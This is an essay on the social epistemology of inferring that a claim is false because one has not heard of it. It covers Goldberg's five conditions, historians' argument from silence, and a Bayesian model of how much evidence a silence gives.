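# Inferring falsehood from silence: "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now"

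## What "I would have heard about it by now" claims

People often reject a claim because none of their sources has reported it, and they usually explain this by saying "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". For example, a football supporter assumes that the club still has its star player because nobody has announced a sale. The inference interests philosophers who work on social epistemology, the study of how people get knowledge from one another, because people who reason this way rely on others as sources even when those others have said nothing. Sanford Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) gives the main philosophical account of the inference.

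In a later essay for newspaper readers, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), Goldberg writes that he has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, so it probably has not. The same reasoning misled a politically progressive friend of his, whom he describes as well educated and news-savvy. When Goldberg mentioned that extreme poverty in the world had fallen significantly over two decades, the friend confidently denied it because he would have heard.

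Rough figures are enough to show how wrong he was. Forking Paths' *Why the world isn't as bad as you think*, a newsletter essay, says that about half of humanity lived in extreme poverty when its author was born and that the share is approaching one in twenty for the next generation. The author then asks whether readers have ever heard that on the news. These are a newsletter's round numbers, but nobody seriously disputes that the share has fallen. The economist Jeffrey Sachs complained to Nieman Watchdog, a journalism site, that coverage of poverty was "pretty sporadic" and that the American press did not cover the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty and disease, at all. "At all" is surely a campaigner's exaggeration, but if it was close to right, the friend could have read a good newspaper every morning for years without learning the fact he denied.

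### Three lines

With *p* standing for whatever claim is at issue, the inference goes:

1. If *p* were true, I would have heard about it by now.
2. I have not heard about it.
3. So *p* is false.

Logicians call this form modus tollens, and it is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. (If it had rained, the grass would be wet; the grass is dry; so it has not rained.) The friend's logic was sound, and he reasoned just as Goldberg did about the tower. Whether the argument succeeds depends on its first premise, which Goldberg calls the truth-to-testimony conditional because it goes from a claim being true to someone having told you about it.

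"If that were true, I would have heard about it by now" can be true for one topic and false for another, even for the same person reading the same newspaper. If the Eiffel Tower fell, most people would probably hear about it, because it stands in the middle of Paris, where anyone nearby could see what had happened, and the story is simple to report. They could more easily miss a fall in world poverty, which happens on no particular day. Statisticians piece it together from household surveys, often years later, and an editor has no picture to print and no event to tie the story to. Coverage is the degree to which a person's sources find, publish and deliver facts of a given kind, so it can vary by topic. Someone with superb coverage of football transfers may have almost none of campus politics or the local prison, two topics that Goldberg says a reader's favourite outlets might well not report.

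A resident who has read nothing about the prison could think "if it were badly run, I would have heard" or "if it were well run, I would have heard", and the same silence would support opposite conclusions. So the resident needs a reason to think that a bad prison would make news when a good one would not. Sometimes that is easy, since newspapers do report riots. Sometimes no reporter has been near the prison in years, and then, as Goldberg observes, the inference only leaves people with whatever belief they already had.

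The middle line also needs care. The friend had just heard from Goldberg that poverty was falling. He meant that none of his usual sources had reported it before that conversation, and he treated their silence as evidence against what Goldberg told him. Hardly anybody holds the conditional without exceptions, either. A careful person will say at most something like "I would almost certainly have heard", which weakens the conclusion to something like Goldberg's "probably". How far it weakens depends on probabilities, including how likely the claim was to begin with.

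### Silence, testimony and ignorance

In ordinary testimony, a speaker says, tells or asserts something, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes as the primary act of testimony. The hearer often seems to have no ground for belief beyond the speaker's word, a difficulty the entry calls the Vulnerability problem. The speaker may lie or be mistaken, but the hearer usually knows whom she is relying on and can ask him how he knows.

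Someone who relies on silence has no source to question. As far as Goldberg tells it, no newspaper had reported to his friend that poverty was not falling. The friend inferred it, counting on a large number of reporters, editors and acquaintances to speak up if things had changed, though none of them knew he was relying on them. Goldberg contrasts this mistake with believing "fake news", where a reader has to tell true reports from false ones. Checking reports more strictly would not have helped the friend, because there was no report to check, and for the same reason no editor will print a correction. People can go badly wrong in this way even if their sources never print anything false.

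The argument from ignorance, "nobody has proved *p*, so *p* is false," looks more like the friend's reasoning than testimony does, and logic textbooks list it as a fallacy. One reason to distrust it is that the same form supports the opposite conclusion, "nobody has disproved *p*, so *p* is true." The arguer moves from silence to a conclusion without claiming that someone would have proved *p* if it were true. Suppose that nobody has shown a new food dye to be harmful. If nobody has tested it, there would be no evidence of harm whether or not the dye was harmful. But if toxicologists have fed it to rats for ten years, using tests that pick up most known kinds of harm, the lack of any such finding is considerable evidence that the dye is harmless.

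Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) point out in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that textbooks often admit such exceptions. They credit Goldberg with the first systematic account, to their knowledge, of what makes some absence-based inferences good. They also discuss Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, who answered critics of the Iraq war by insisting that a lack of evidence of weapons of mass destruction was not evidence that there were none. Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think that he had no warrant for saying so. His claim is reasonable about places nobody has searched, but inspectors had searched Iraq, and what their failure to find weapons showed depended on whether such a search would have found any that existed.

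Goldberg's friend did not commit the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, because he stated the conditional his inference relied on. His mistake was relying on a false conditional. Logic cannot correct that mistake; someone has to find out what his sources do and do not report.

### Historians, and an elder brother

Historians had studied the same inference more than a century earlier, because they cannot go back and check what happened. In *Introduction to the Study of History* (English translation 1898), the Sorbonne scholars Langlois and Seignobos discuss the "argument from silence", which infers that an event did not happen because no document mentions it. They trace it to the everyday feeling that "If it were true, we should have heard of it". They reply that the argument would be justified in general only if someone had observed and written down every fact and every record had survived,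 and neither is the case.

Langlois and Seignobos remark that anyone who collects a particular sort of fact, such as earthquakes, cases of rabies or whales stranded on the shore, learns that it is much more common than people think. The authorities keep other facts out of the record, even though everybody knows them at the time. For example, no document records a peasant's complaint, so an unthinking historian concludes that the peasants had nothing to complain about. Langlois and Seignobos blame this mistake for the legend of the "good old times".

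Historians accept an inference from silence in only two cases. In the first, the author of a document meant to record every fact of some class and knew them all. Tacitus set out to list the peoples of Germany, so a people missing from his list was not there. In the second, the fact is so striking that the author could not have left it out. If the Franks had held regular assemblies, Gregory of Tours could not have described the life of their kings without mentioning those assemblies. But this second inference can fail. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD in detail, in letters that do not mention the destruction of Pompeii and Herculaneum, so the same reasoning would wrongly conclude that both towns survived.

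The inference also appears in computer science, in work on how a program might reason about its own beliefs. In *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, Robert Moore (1985) asks why he believes that he has no older brother. His reason is that he thinks he would know about an older brother if he had one, and he knows of none. His parents never told him that he had no older brother, and he did not work it out by weighing evidence. Moore distinguishes this inference, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, from reasoning by rule of thumb. If most MIT graduates are eldest sons and he is an MIT graduate, he may guess that he is an eldest son, but the guess can be false even when both premises are true.

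So if Moore does turn out to have an older brother (say, a child his parents gave up for adoption and never mentioned), he has to admit that he was wrong to think he would have known, rather than treat the brother as an unlucky exception to a good rule. Likewise, if Goldberg's friend means his conditional strictly, he cannot accept the news about poverty and still believe that he would already have heard it if it were true.

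Moore's premise concerns what he would know by any route, including hearing. Psychologists have studied this broader kind of reasoning. Collins (1978), in *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning*, collected about sixty answers to everyday questions from four people and found it repeatedly. He asked one of them whether the Nile is longer than the Mekong. The man thought so, because a book on rivers he had read in junior high school included the Amazon and the Nile but not the Mekong. Then he hesitated, saying it could be "just an American view". His answer was correct, but he was right to hesitate. The Mekong is more than 4,000 kilometres long, and its omission from the book was better evidence of where American attention lay at the time than of the river's length.

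People draw a stronger inference from a failure to remember when the person is an expert or the experience is memorable. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, gave 14 undergraduates short scenarios and asked for ratings from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly so). One question asked how likely it is that someone who has seen an oriole and a starling has also seen a robin. The average rating across such questions was 1.26, but it dropped to −0.78 when the scenario added that the person could not remember the experience. With that addition, the average was lower if the person was an expert on the subject (−1.46) than if they were a novice (−0.10). The addition also lowered ratings more for memorable items (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for forgettable ones (from 0.12 to −0.59).

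Those results come from a few students judging imaginary people's memories, so the numbers do not mean much. But it makes sense that failing to recall a fact counts as stronger evidence against it when the fact is more important and the person is better informed. This pattern may also explain part of what went wrong with the poverty claim. A man who follows the news closely will tend to see himself as the expert in the scenario and trust his own failure to recall something more, even though his expertise is in what the news contains.

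### What has to go right

Goldberg's essay lists what a reader assumes in relying on silence: that the facts are readily observable, that reporters are competent and would succeed in publishing what they find, and that the reader would come across the reports in the course of an ordinary day. The words "by now" add a demand about time. That makes four things which have to go right. Somebody has to find out, somebody has to publish, the report has to reach the person, and enough time has to have passed for all of this to happen. (In his academic work Goldberg divides the ground a little differently, into five conditions.)

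A break at any one of these points is enough to keep the news from the reader, however strong the others are. If students who suffer harassment tell nobody, even the best newspaper cannot report it. If the local paper has closed, a council clerk may know all about a scandal that no one publishes. People who do not read trade journals will miss a thorough report in one. And if a club sold its star player an hour ago, the news may not be out yet. To the reader, each of these cases looks the same as there being nothing to report.

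Whether we would have heard about *p* also depends on whether *p* is an event or a standing condition. An event, such as a collapse or a transfer, happens on a particular date, and a reporter can go and see it. A standing condition, such as the state of a prison or the amount of harassment at a university, continues whether or not anyone looks, and there is no particular day to report it. This is true of world poverty even when it is changing, because it changes too slowly to be news on any one day.

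A future danger is even harder to rule out this way. Take a bridge with a crack in one of its girders. The crack is a hazard, something that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so. A collapse would be an incident, an event in which the harm (or some specified kind of failure) has occurred. A driver who has heard of no collapse can be very confident that there has been none, for the same reasons that Goldberg can be confident about the Eiffel Tower. But that silence gives her much less reason to think that the girder is sound, since a cracked bridge can carry traffic for years. To judge that, she would need to know whether an engineer has inspected the girder and whether the engineer's warning would have reached her.

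## Goldberg's conditions for knowing something from silence

Goldberg's essay for newspaper readers leaves open when silence is good enough evidence for knowledge. He is more exact in *Relying on Others* (2010), a book about how far a person's knowledge depends on other people. Its sixth chapter, which has the same title as his 2011 essay, sets out five conditions. He thinks that when all five hold, a belief drawn from silence is reliable enough for knowledge.

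*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, by Bayruns García, is about societies where injustice makes this inference fail, but it includes a good case for testing Goldberg's conditions. Victoria, who works in present-day Manhattan, overhears a co-worker telling somebody that Canada has declared war on the United States. A few minutes later she thinks it over and rejects it, at least partly because she would have heard by now from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Canada has not declared war, so she is right, and the question is whether she knows it.

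### Victoria and the rumour of war

The source existence condition holds if someone in Victoria's community is disposed to report on matters like this one. The *Times* is, so it holds here. It would fail if all of Manhattan's newsrooms had closed, leaving only a few magazines of crosswords and recipes. Victoria could still read every day and see no mention of a war, but nobody she read would have mentioned one. The condition also fails for smaller matters, such as which of two neighbours started a quarrel, because nobody regularly reports them to the public.

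The reliable coverage condition requires that the source also be reliable in uncovering and publicising truths of the relevant kind. A declaration of war is easy to uncover because a government makes one in order to be heard. But if the co-worker instead said that the Canadian cabinet had secretly voted to go to war next spring, the newspapers' silence would give Victoria little reason to reject the rumour, because reporters would probably not have found out about the vote. A source can also uncover a truth but fail to publicise it, as when reporters learn of a declaration and censors forbid them to print it.

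Reliable coverage is different from accuracy. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, points out that the truth-to-testimony conditional (which Goldberg calls a "transition" in some publications) runs in the opposite direction to the step people take when they believe what they are told. Victoria needs a newspaper that does not make things up if she is to believe its report of a war, but she needs one that does not miss things if she is to rely on its silence.

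News also passes through several people and organizations. The philosopher Axel Gelfert calls the spread of evidence beyond whoever first found it "epistemic penetration", and Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with him that silence is uninformative without it. A global news agency relies on its reporters in the field, and national agencies rely on the global one, so a story can be lost at any of these steps.

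Goldberg's sufficient interval condition requires some coordination between how soon a person expects news and how soon the source could discover it. Bayruns García supposes that Victoria expects to see a declaration of war on the *Times*'s website within an hour. The example has a small flaw, because she rejects the rumour only a few minutes after overhearing it. If Canada had declared war a quarter of an hour earlier and the co-worker had heard about it from a cousin in Ottawa, the website might not have reported it yet. Victoria can therefore be very confident that Canada did not declare war yesterday, but rather less confident that it did not do so in the last half hour.

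News used to take much longer to arrive. Congress declared war on Britain in June 1812. A month later, a British force from Canada captured the American fort on Mackinac Island, in Lake Huron. The fort's commander first learned of the war when the attackers demanded his surrender. If he had reasoned the day before that he would have heard about a war, he would have been wrong, even though his government meant to tell him.

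The silence condition is that Victoria has in fact come across no relevant report. This has to mean a report from the sources she relies on, because otherwise the co-worker's remark would count and she would fail the condition at once. She can also fail it without realizing. In *Spreading the Credit* (Palermos 2015), Victoria's inference starts from her belief that she cannot remember anyone informing her of a war. If she had glimpsed the headline on a stranger's phone at breakfast and forgotten it, that belief would still be true, but her sources would not have been silent.

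The condition can fail even when the event in question has not happened. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention an obituary of the elder George Bush that the website of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published by mistake on 30 December 2012. Bush lived until 2018. A reader who saw the obituary could no longer reason that he would have heard if Bush had died, because he had already read a report of the death. He needed some other way to find out that Bush was alive.

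Finally, the receptivity condition holds if Victoria would come across whatever relevant reports her sources offered. On a day without a war, this condition can fail without her noticing, because there is no report for her to miss. Suppose her phone lost its connection last night and she has not noticed. She looks for news of a war and finds none on a page that loaded yesterday. Canada is at peace and the *Times* covers the news as well as ever, but Victoria can no longer learn anything from its silence.

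The report does not have to reach a person directly. In one of Palermos's examples, a parent knows that Madonna was still alive this morning because their daughter, who avidly follows the singer on Twitter, looked fine at breakfast.

Goldberg offers the five conditions as jointly sufficient, not as necessary. If one of them fails, Victoria may still know that there is no war, because she has just had lunch with the Canadian consul. Source existence is logically redundant, since nobody can have a reliable source without having a source, and Pedersen and Kallestrup combine it with reliable coverage and sufficient interval into a single condition. Asking separately who would have told you is still useful, because people who say "I would have heard" often cannot name anybody.

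### Right by luck

Even if all five conditions hold and Canada is at peace, Victoria could still be right by luck. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief may not be knowledge. The usual diagnosis of his cases, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the person has very solid grounds but could easily have been wrong. In a later example from Alvin Goldman, a driver passes through a district full of painted barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but he would have believed the same of the fakes.

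In the newspaper version, censors control every paper in Manhattan except one, and nobody has noticed. This morning Victoria bought the uncensored paper because it lay on top of the pile. She saw no report of a war and concluded that there wasn't one. The paper's reporters would have covered a war, there has been time, and she would have read the story. The five conditions seem to hold for that paper. But if she had taken the next one down, she would have drawn the same conclusion just as confidently from a paper that would have hidden the war. Goldberg therefore adds that the belief must not be a Gettier case. A true belief that meets this condition as well as the other five counts as knowledge.

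Robert Nozick tried to exclude luck in a different way. He proposed that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. A belief that rests on a true truth-to-testimony conditional meets this condition almost automatically. If Canada had declared war, Victoria would have heard, and (assuming she trusts the *Times*) she would have stopped believing that the countries were at peace. Philosophers call this property "sensitivity", but Goldberg uses that word for something else.

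### Justified without knowing

On Goldberg's account, a person's belief is justified if she is sensitive to the social conditions that make it likely that the five conditions hold. These social conditions are the institutions and practices through which her community produces and spreads news. She is sensitive to them when her expectations respond to how news works where she lives. Somebody who has lived with newspapers for years usually has a feel for what they report, how fast, and what they never print. Victoria draws on that feel when she expects to hear about a war, and she does not need a theory of journalism to do so.

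So whether she knows depends on whether the conditions actually hold at the time, and whether she is justified depends on whether she has good reason to count on them. Goldberg ties this to process reliabilism, Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a type of process that tends to produce true beliefs. A process is globally reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs in the kinds of circumstances where people ordinarily use it, and locally reliable if it does so in circumstances relevantly like the present ones. According to Palermos's account of the book, justification requires only global reliability, while knowledge requires both.

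A belief based on silence can be justified without being knowledge. Bayruns García gives the case of an hour in which none of Victoria's papers can report a foreign declaration of war, perhaps because a fault has cut off their wire services. Victoria is unaware of this and reasons as usual. If Canada is at peace, her belief that it is at peace is true, but it isn't knowledge, because a declaration would not have reached her during that hour. On Goldberg's view, Bayruns García explains, she is still justified, because conditionals of the form "if that were true, I would have heard" are true often enough, even though this one is false.

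If Canada did declare war during the same hour, Victoria's conclusion would be false but, on Goldberg's view, still justified for the same reason. Her conditional would also have to be false, since the argument is valid and she has heard nothing.

It is harder to say that Goldberg's friend was justified in denying that world poverty had fallen. His sources had been missing the story for about two decades rather than an hour. Someone who understood how newspapers choose stories might have suspected that they would miss it. If so, his belief was unjustified as well as false, however closely he followed the news.

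Bayruns García and Palermos describe the relation between knowledge and justification slightly differently. Bayruns García writes that knowledge from silence need only satisfy the reliability conditions, whereas justification also involves sensitivity. Taken literally, this lets someone know without being justified. Suppose Victoria has a colleague, Walter, who thinks he would have heard about absolutely anything, even secret cabinet votes and neighbours' quarrels. He also rejects the rumour of war, and he reads the same papers as Victoria, so all five conditions hold for him. On Bayruns García's wording, he seems to know that there is no war. On Palermos's wording, knowledge also requires global reliability, so Walter does not know this if trusting silence about everything mostly gives him false beliefs.

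Palermos's version is closer to what reliabilists usually say, and it probably gives the better verdict on Walter. But that verdict depends on how we describe the process he is using. Inferring from silence about anything at all is unreliable, while inferring from silence about wars is very reliable, and Walter is doing both. Reliabilists call this the generality problem: reliability belongs to types of process, every actual inference belongs to many types, and we need some way to decide which type counts. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, notes that Goldberg sets the problem aside. That is reasonable in a book with another purpose, but it leaves a gap when we apply his view to silence, because a man's trust in his newspaper can look reliable or hopeless depending on how broadly we define the topic.

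### Same reasoning, different newspapers

Suppose Victoria has a twin in another city, where the government has for years kept all news of wars out of papers that otherwise look just like Victoria's. The twin overhears the same rumour and rejects it for the same reasons. Both are right that the rumour is false, but only Victoria knows it.

Any reliabilist would accept that much, but Goldberg goes further and says that the difference can affect justification. Two people who are "as alike skin-in as any two distinct individuals can be" may differ in how reliable their beliefs from silence are, because only one of them has highly reliable coverage of the matter. So they may also differ in how justified they are, although nothing in their heads is different.

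Many philosophers resist this. The twin has done nothing wrong, and neither woman can tell by reflection which city she lives in. If they have the same reasons, it is hard to see how one could have a better reason than the other. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, describes the leading objection to reliabilism in similar terms, as the complaint that reliabilism does not require the believer herself to be rational or responsible. The objection also applies to Victoria. If she would have reasoned the same way in the censored city, one may doubt that she has much of a reason in her own city.

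Goldberg answers an objection of this kind that the philosopher Frederick Schmitt raised about testimony. A doctor tests you thoroughly for strep throat and tells you that you certainly have it. In a variant, the doctor only appears to be thorough and is guessing. Schmitt's intuition is that you are equally justified in both cases. Goldberg replies that the only support for this is that you cannot tell the cases apart, and that anyone who accepts the intuition gives up the link between justification and truth. If justification makes a belief likely to be true, you have less of it when the doctor is guessing.

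Gerken doubts that this will persuade traditional reliabilists, since they can keep the link in another way. Suppose that doctors are in general very reliable about medical matters. A patient who trusts an apparently careful doctor is then using a method that mostly leads to the truth, so if her doctor happens to be guessing, she lacks knowledge but is still justified. The same reasoning works for silence during the hour when the wire services fail, and Goldberg himself gives the same verdict in that case. It does not work in the censored city, where trusting the papers to report wars would fail whenever there was one.

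Because Goldberg requires sensitivity, he has another reply to the objection about the censored city. The twin has lived there for years and has had some chance to notice what her papers leave out. Perhaps a cousin came home wounded from a war that no paper had mentioned. If she kept trusting the papers' silence after that, her own thinking is at fault, not just her surroundings. So the objection does less damage to his account of silence than to his account of testimony, where the fault may lie entirely with the speaker.

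The twin's chance of noticing may be slim, though. People learn how good their coverage is from facts that eventually reach them. A reader whose paper is slow will find out when the news arrives late. If the paper omits a whole class of facts, she won't learn that it missed any unless somebody else tells her. The twin might have tested her expectations against everything she ever learned and still be wrong about wars. Goldberg has to call her belief unjustified, and anyone who shares Schmitt's intuition will think that harsh.

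### Who gets the credit

*Relying on Others* argues that a person's justification can depend on what happens in other people's minds. Goldberg holds that in testimony, the speaker's thinking is part of the process by which the hearer forms her belief, so a careless speaker can leave a hearer less justified. He calls this the extendedness hypothesis. It cannot apply to Victoria, because her belief does not come from any speaker. Goldberg instead explains the social side of her belief through the news institutions that have shaped her expectations and on which the accuracy of those expectations depends.

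It is not obvious that cases divide so neatly into testimony and the rest. Malmgren, reviewing *Relying on Others* for the journal *Mind*, imagines seeing someone run furiously from the beach and concluding that a tsunami is coming. The runner has not told anybody anything, yet the reliability of that belief depends on what the runner saw and made of it. Malmgren asks why the belief-forming process should not include what happens in the runner's head. She points out that Goldberg's reasons for treating silence separately do not seem to apply to this case, where there is at least something to see.

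Palermos accepts the five conditions as more or less uncontroversial, but denies that Goldberg has shown Victoria's justification to be social. He argues that, on Goldberg's own account, her community supplies the background she needs to have beliefs of this kind, but whether those beliefs are reliable depends on how well she has set her expectations, and so on her alone. He also thinks Goldberg's remark about the two people who are alike "skin-in" contradicts the rest of the account. If two people in communities with different coverage are both reliable, each must have fitted her expectations to her own community, so they are not alike inside.

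Palermos is right about two people who are both reliable, but Goldberg's pair differ in reliability. Palermos allows in a footnote that two people may hold the same conditionals while at least one of them is unreliable. In such a pair, the difference comes from their surroundings, as Goldberg claimed. Reliability can also come in degrees here, because the share of a person's truth-to-testimony conditionals that are true can be anything from none to all. Palermos denies this on the grounds that each conditional is either true or false.

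A narrower criticism still holds. Eyesight is reliable only in decent light, but we don't call seeing a social achievement because of that. Goldberg needs to explain why depending on newspapers makes knowing something from silence a social achievement.

Palermos tries to supply one with virtue reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief that a person reaches through her own cognitive abilities, so that she deserves credit for it. In the version he adopts, she only needs to deserve a significant share of the credit. Victoria has learned what her papers cover, recalls seeing no report, and draws the right conclusion, so she deserves a good part of the credit. The rest goes to the people she relies on. Palermos anticipates the objection that daylight should then get credit for what we see, and he answers that credit goes only to those who contribute intentionally. Reporters qualify because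 they intend to report the kind of thing readers rely on them to report.

This does distinguish newspapers from daylight. It is less clear what the reporters get credit for, since they had nothing to write about Canada that day. They probably get it for keeping watch, as a night watchman deserves some credit for a quiet night if he would have noticed a burglar. Palermos's own example of the parent who knows that Madonna is alive is more awkward for him. The daughter isn't trying to inform anyone at breakfast, but her parent still learns something from her cheerful face. Palermos could give the credit to whoever posts news of the singer, but the parent relied on the daughter too.

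On either view, Victoria knows that there is no war only if her sources would have told her of one. The two views might differ over blame. If reporters share the credit when a silence is accurate, they can presumably also be partly at fault when it misleads.

### What people may expect of one another

Goldberg later argues, in *To the Best of Our Knowledge* (2018), that people are entitled to expect certain things of one another as knowers, and that how good a person's belief is depends partly on whether she has met those expectations. His collection *Foundations and applications of social epistemology* (2021) reprints the essay on coverage along with "Should Have Known", which concerns people who lack knowledge that others were entitled to expect of them. For example, a patient may expect a doctor to keep up with the medical journals. If the doctor has missed a finding that overturns the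 usual treatment, her belief in that treatment is worse than it would seem from the evidence she has.

Expecting something of a person in this sense is different from predicting that they will do it. A teacher may rightly expect her pupils to do their homework while predicting that half of them will not. An inference from silence needs the prediction. Suppose a clinic promises to phone every patient whose blood test is abnormal, but loses one result in five. A patient's right to a call means that the clinic has wronged her if she hears nothing and turns out to be ill. But it does not change the fact that one in five patients with abnormal results will hear nothing, just like patients with normal results.

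Other people also have expectations of the person who relies on silence. A ship's captain might say she would have heard if there were a wreck in the channel, when a month of the coastguard's notices lies unopened on her desk. She fails the receptivity condition. So does a second captain, who reads everything but whose radio broke an hour ago without her noticing. Judged by the five conditions alone, the two are in the same position, and neither knows that the channel is clear. But the second captain may well be justified, like Victoria in the hour when the wires were down. The first captain's crew were entitled to expect her to read her notices, and if one of those notices reports a wreck, then on Goldberg's later view it counts against her belief even though she never opened it.

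## How much evidence a silence gives

Goldberg requires that a person's sources be reliable but doesn't say how reliable. Pedersen and Kallestrup come closer to giving a figure in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*. They start from the familiar principle that it is true that snow is white if and only if snow is white. Their counterpart for evidence, the Evidential Equivalence Schema, is that for a high proportion of claims, a person has evidence for a claim through her source if and only if the claim is true. Her source must therefore miss very few true claims and seldom report false ones.

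### From no evidence to evidence against

Suppose the schema holds both for the claim that Canada has declared war and for the claim that it has not. Victoria relies on the *Times*, and the argument goes:

1. Victoria has no evidence that Canada has declared war.
2. If Canada had declared war, she would have evidence that it had.
3. So Canada has not declared war.
4. If Canada has not declared war, she has evidence that it has not.
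5. So she has evidence that Canada has not declared war.

Lines 1 to 3 are the familiar inference. Lines 4 and 5 add a step, from Victoria having no evidence of war to her having evidence of peace. Pedersen and Kallestrup conclude that lacking evidence good enough to justify believing a claim is itself evidence good enough to justify believing the opposite.

Line 4 is odd, though. No newspaper prints the news that Canada has not declared war, so the only evidence of peace Victoria is likely to have is the silence itself. Anyone who doubts that silence can be evidence will reject line 4, and the derivation won't win him over. (Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss separately how an absence can be evidence, and they say that their proposal also has a probabilistic reading.)

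The argument also uses the schema twice, so errors can add up. If the schema fails for 5 claims in 100, the step from having no evidence for a claim to having evidence against it can fail for as many as 10. Pedersen and Kallestrup accept that the schema can't realistically be expected to hold in some subjects. Arithmetic may be one, because logicians have shown that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

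When the events in question are rare, a source can meet the schema's requirement for "a high proportion of claims" even if its silence is worthless as evidence. Suppose a newspaper never reports wars, and one war breaks out during the year. Of the 365 daily claims that "a war began today", 364 are false and the reader has no evidence for them, as the schema requires. The newspaper fails only on the day the war begins, so it meets the requirement for over 99% of the claims.

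Pedersen and Kallestrup can reply to this, because they allow that reliability may depend on what would happen in nearby possible situations as well as on what does happen. The days on which a war might have begun then count too, and the newspaper would have failed to report the war on all of them. But this amounts to asking how often the reader would hear of a war if there were one, and we can ask that directly.

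### A number for "I would have heard"

The coverage probability, *c*, is the chance that, if the claim were true, a report of it would have reached the person by now. It is the product of three chances:

*c* = (chance that someone finds the fact) × (chance that someone publishes it, once found) × (chance that the person sees it, once published)

The second and third chances are each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so we can multiply all three without assuming that the steps are independent. Each is the chance of something happening by now, so *c* usually grows as time passes. The product does not include Goldberg's silence condition because the silence is what the person observes.

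The effect of a silence is easiest to work out in odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. If nobody ever publishes false reports of the kind in question, then:

odds of *p* after the silence = odds of *p* before × (1 − *c*)

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) set it out in the same form in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*. To revise the odds of a claim, we multiply them by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If *p* is true, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − *c*. If *p* is false and nobody publishes false reports, hearing nothing is certain, so the ratio is 1 − *c*.

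Imagine a man who reads his local paper cover to cover, follows his football club and lives near the prison. He hears one rumour that the club sold its goalkeeper last week and another that the prison guards have been beating inmates. Before he considers what he has or hasn't read, he gives each rumour a 10% chance of being true.

Suppose the chance that football reporters would find out about a sale is 0.98, the chance that they would then publish it is 0.98, and the chance that he would see the story is 0.99. Then *c* is about 0.95, and the silence lowers the odds from 1:9 to about 1:180, a probability of just over 0.5%. For the beatings, suppose the chance that anyone outside finds out is 0.6, the chance that the paper then prints it is 0.5, and he is certain to read it if it does. Then *c* is 0.3, and the odds fall only from 1:9 to about 1:13, so the rumour still has about a 7% chance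 of being true.

He has heard nothing about either rumour, and he would probably say "I would have heard" just as readily about both. But the silence has made the sale about eighteen times less likely than he first thought, and has barely changed how likely the beatings are.

Since *c* is a product of chances, it can't be higher than the lowest of them. Even if the paper printed everything it learned about the prison, *c* would be only 0.6, and the rumour would still have about a 4% chance of being true. Reading more carefully wouldn't help, because the man already reads every page. To get stronger evidence from silence, he would need to rely on someone more likely to find out what the guards are doing.

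When every step is strong, the total chance of a miss is roughly the sum of the chances at each step (2%, 2% and 1% for the goalkeeper, or about 5%). Small differences in *c* then matter a lot. Raising *c* from 0.95 to 0.99 divides the remaining odds that the claim is true by five, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.34 changes them very little. So anyone who claims near certainty from a silence needs to know whether their sources miss one story in twenty or one in a hundred, and very few people know that.

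### Weak evidence and no evidence

By this calculation, a silence is some evidence against *p* whenever *c* is above zero, as long as false reports are rarer than true ones. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, proves the general point, contrary to the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If bear tracks are more likely to appear around his cabin when a bear has visited, looking and finding none makes a visit less likely, whatever probability he began with, as long as he was not already certain.

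He also describes two ways to get no evidence at all. One is never to look outside, just as an untested food dye shows no harm. The other is to have a friend staying who covers up bear tracks, so that there are none to see however carefully he looks. In both situations *c* is zero, but the man who stayed indoors knows that he hasn't looked, while someone who hasn't noticed what his friend does will inspect the snow and come back reassured.

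Stephens notes that his argument shows only which way a belief should move, not how far. This is probably why the motto survives. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's explanation that when something makes only a small difference, people often find it harmless to say it makes none. A man whose belief in the prison rumour falls from 10% to 7% has some evidence against it, but he would not be badly wrong to say he had learned nothing. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly regard the textbook examples of that fallacy as weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

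A set of sources can be more or less complete. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, illustrate this with a staff picnic. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming, and she answers that Smith hasn't said he's not. If nobody has replied to her invitation yet, you learn nothing from this. If everybody has replied, Smith is coming. In between, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the share of people who have replied. That share plays the same role as *c*, at least if people who can't come reply as quickly as everyone else.

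False reports weaken the evidence from silence less than the schema suggests. If one false rumour in ten got into print, the man would divide by 0.9 instead of 1, and the odds in the goalkeeper case would fall to 0.055 times their earlier value instead of 0.05.

### Ten silent newspapers

Several weak sources together can be as informative as one strong source. Suppose the man reads ten papers, each with a 0.3 chance of bringing him the story about the prison, and each gets its stories independently of the rest. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. So *c* is about 0.97, slightly higher than for the goalkeeper, and hearing nothing lowers the probability of the rumour from 10% to about 0.3%.

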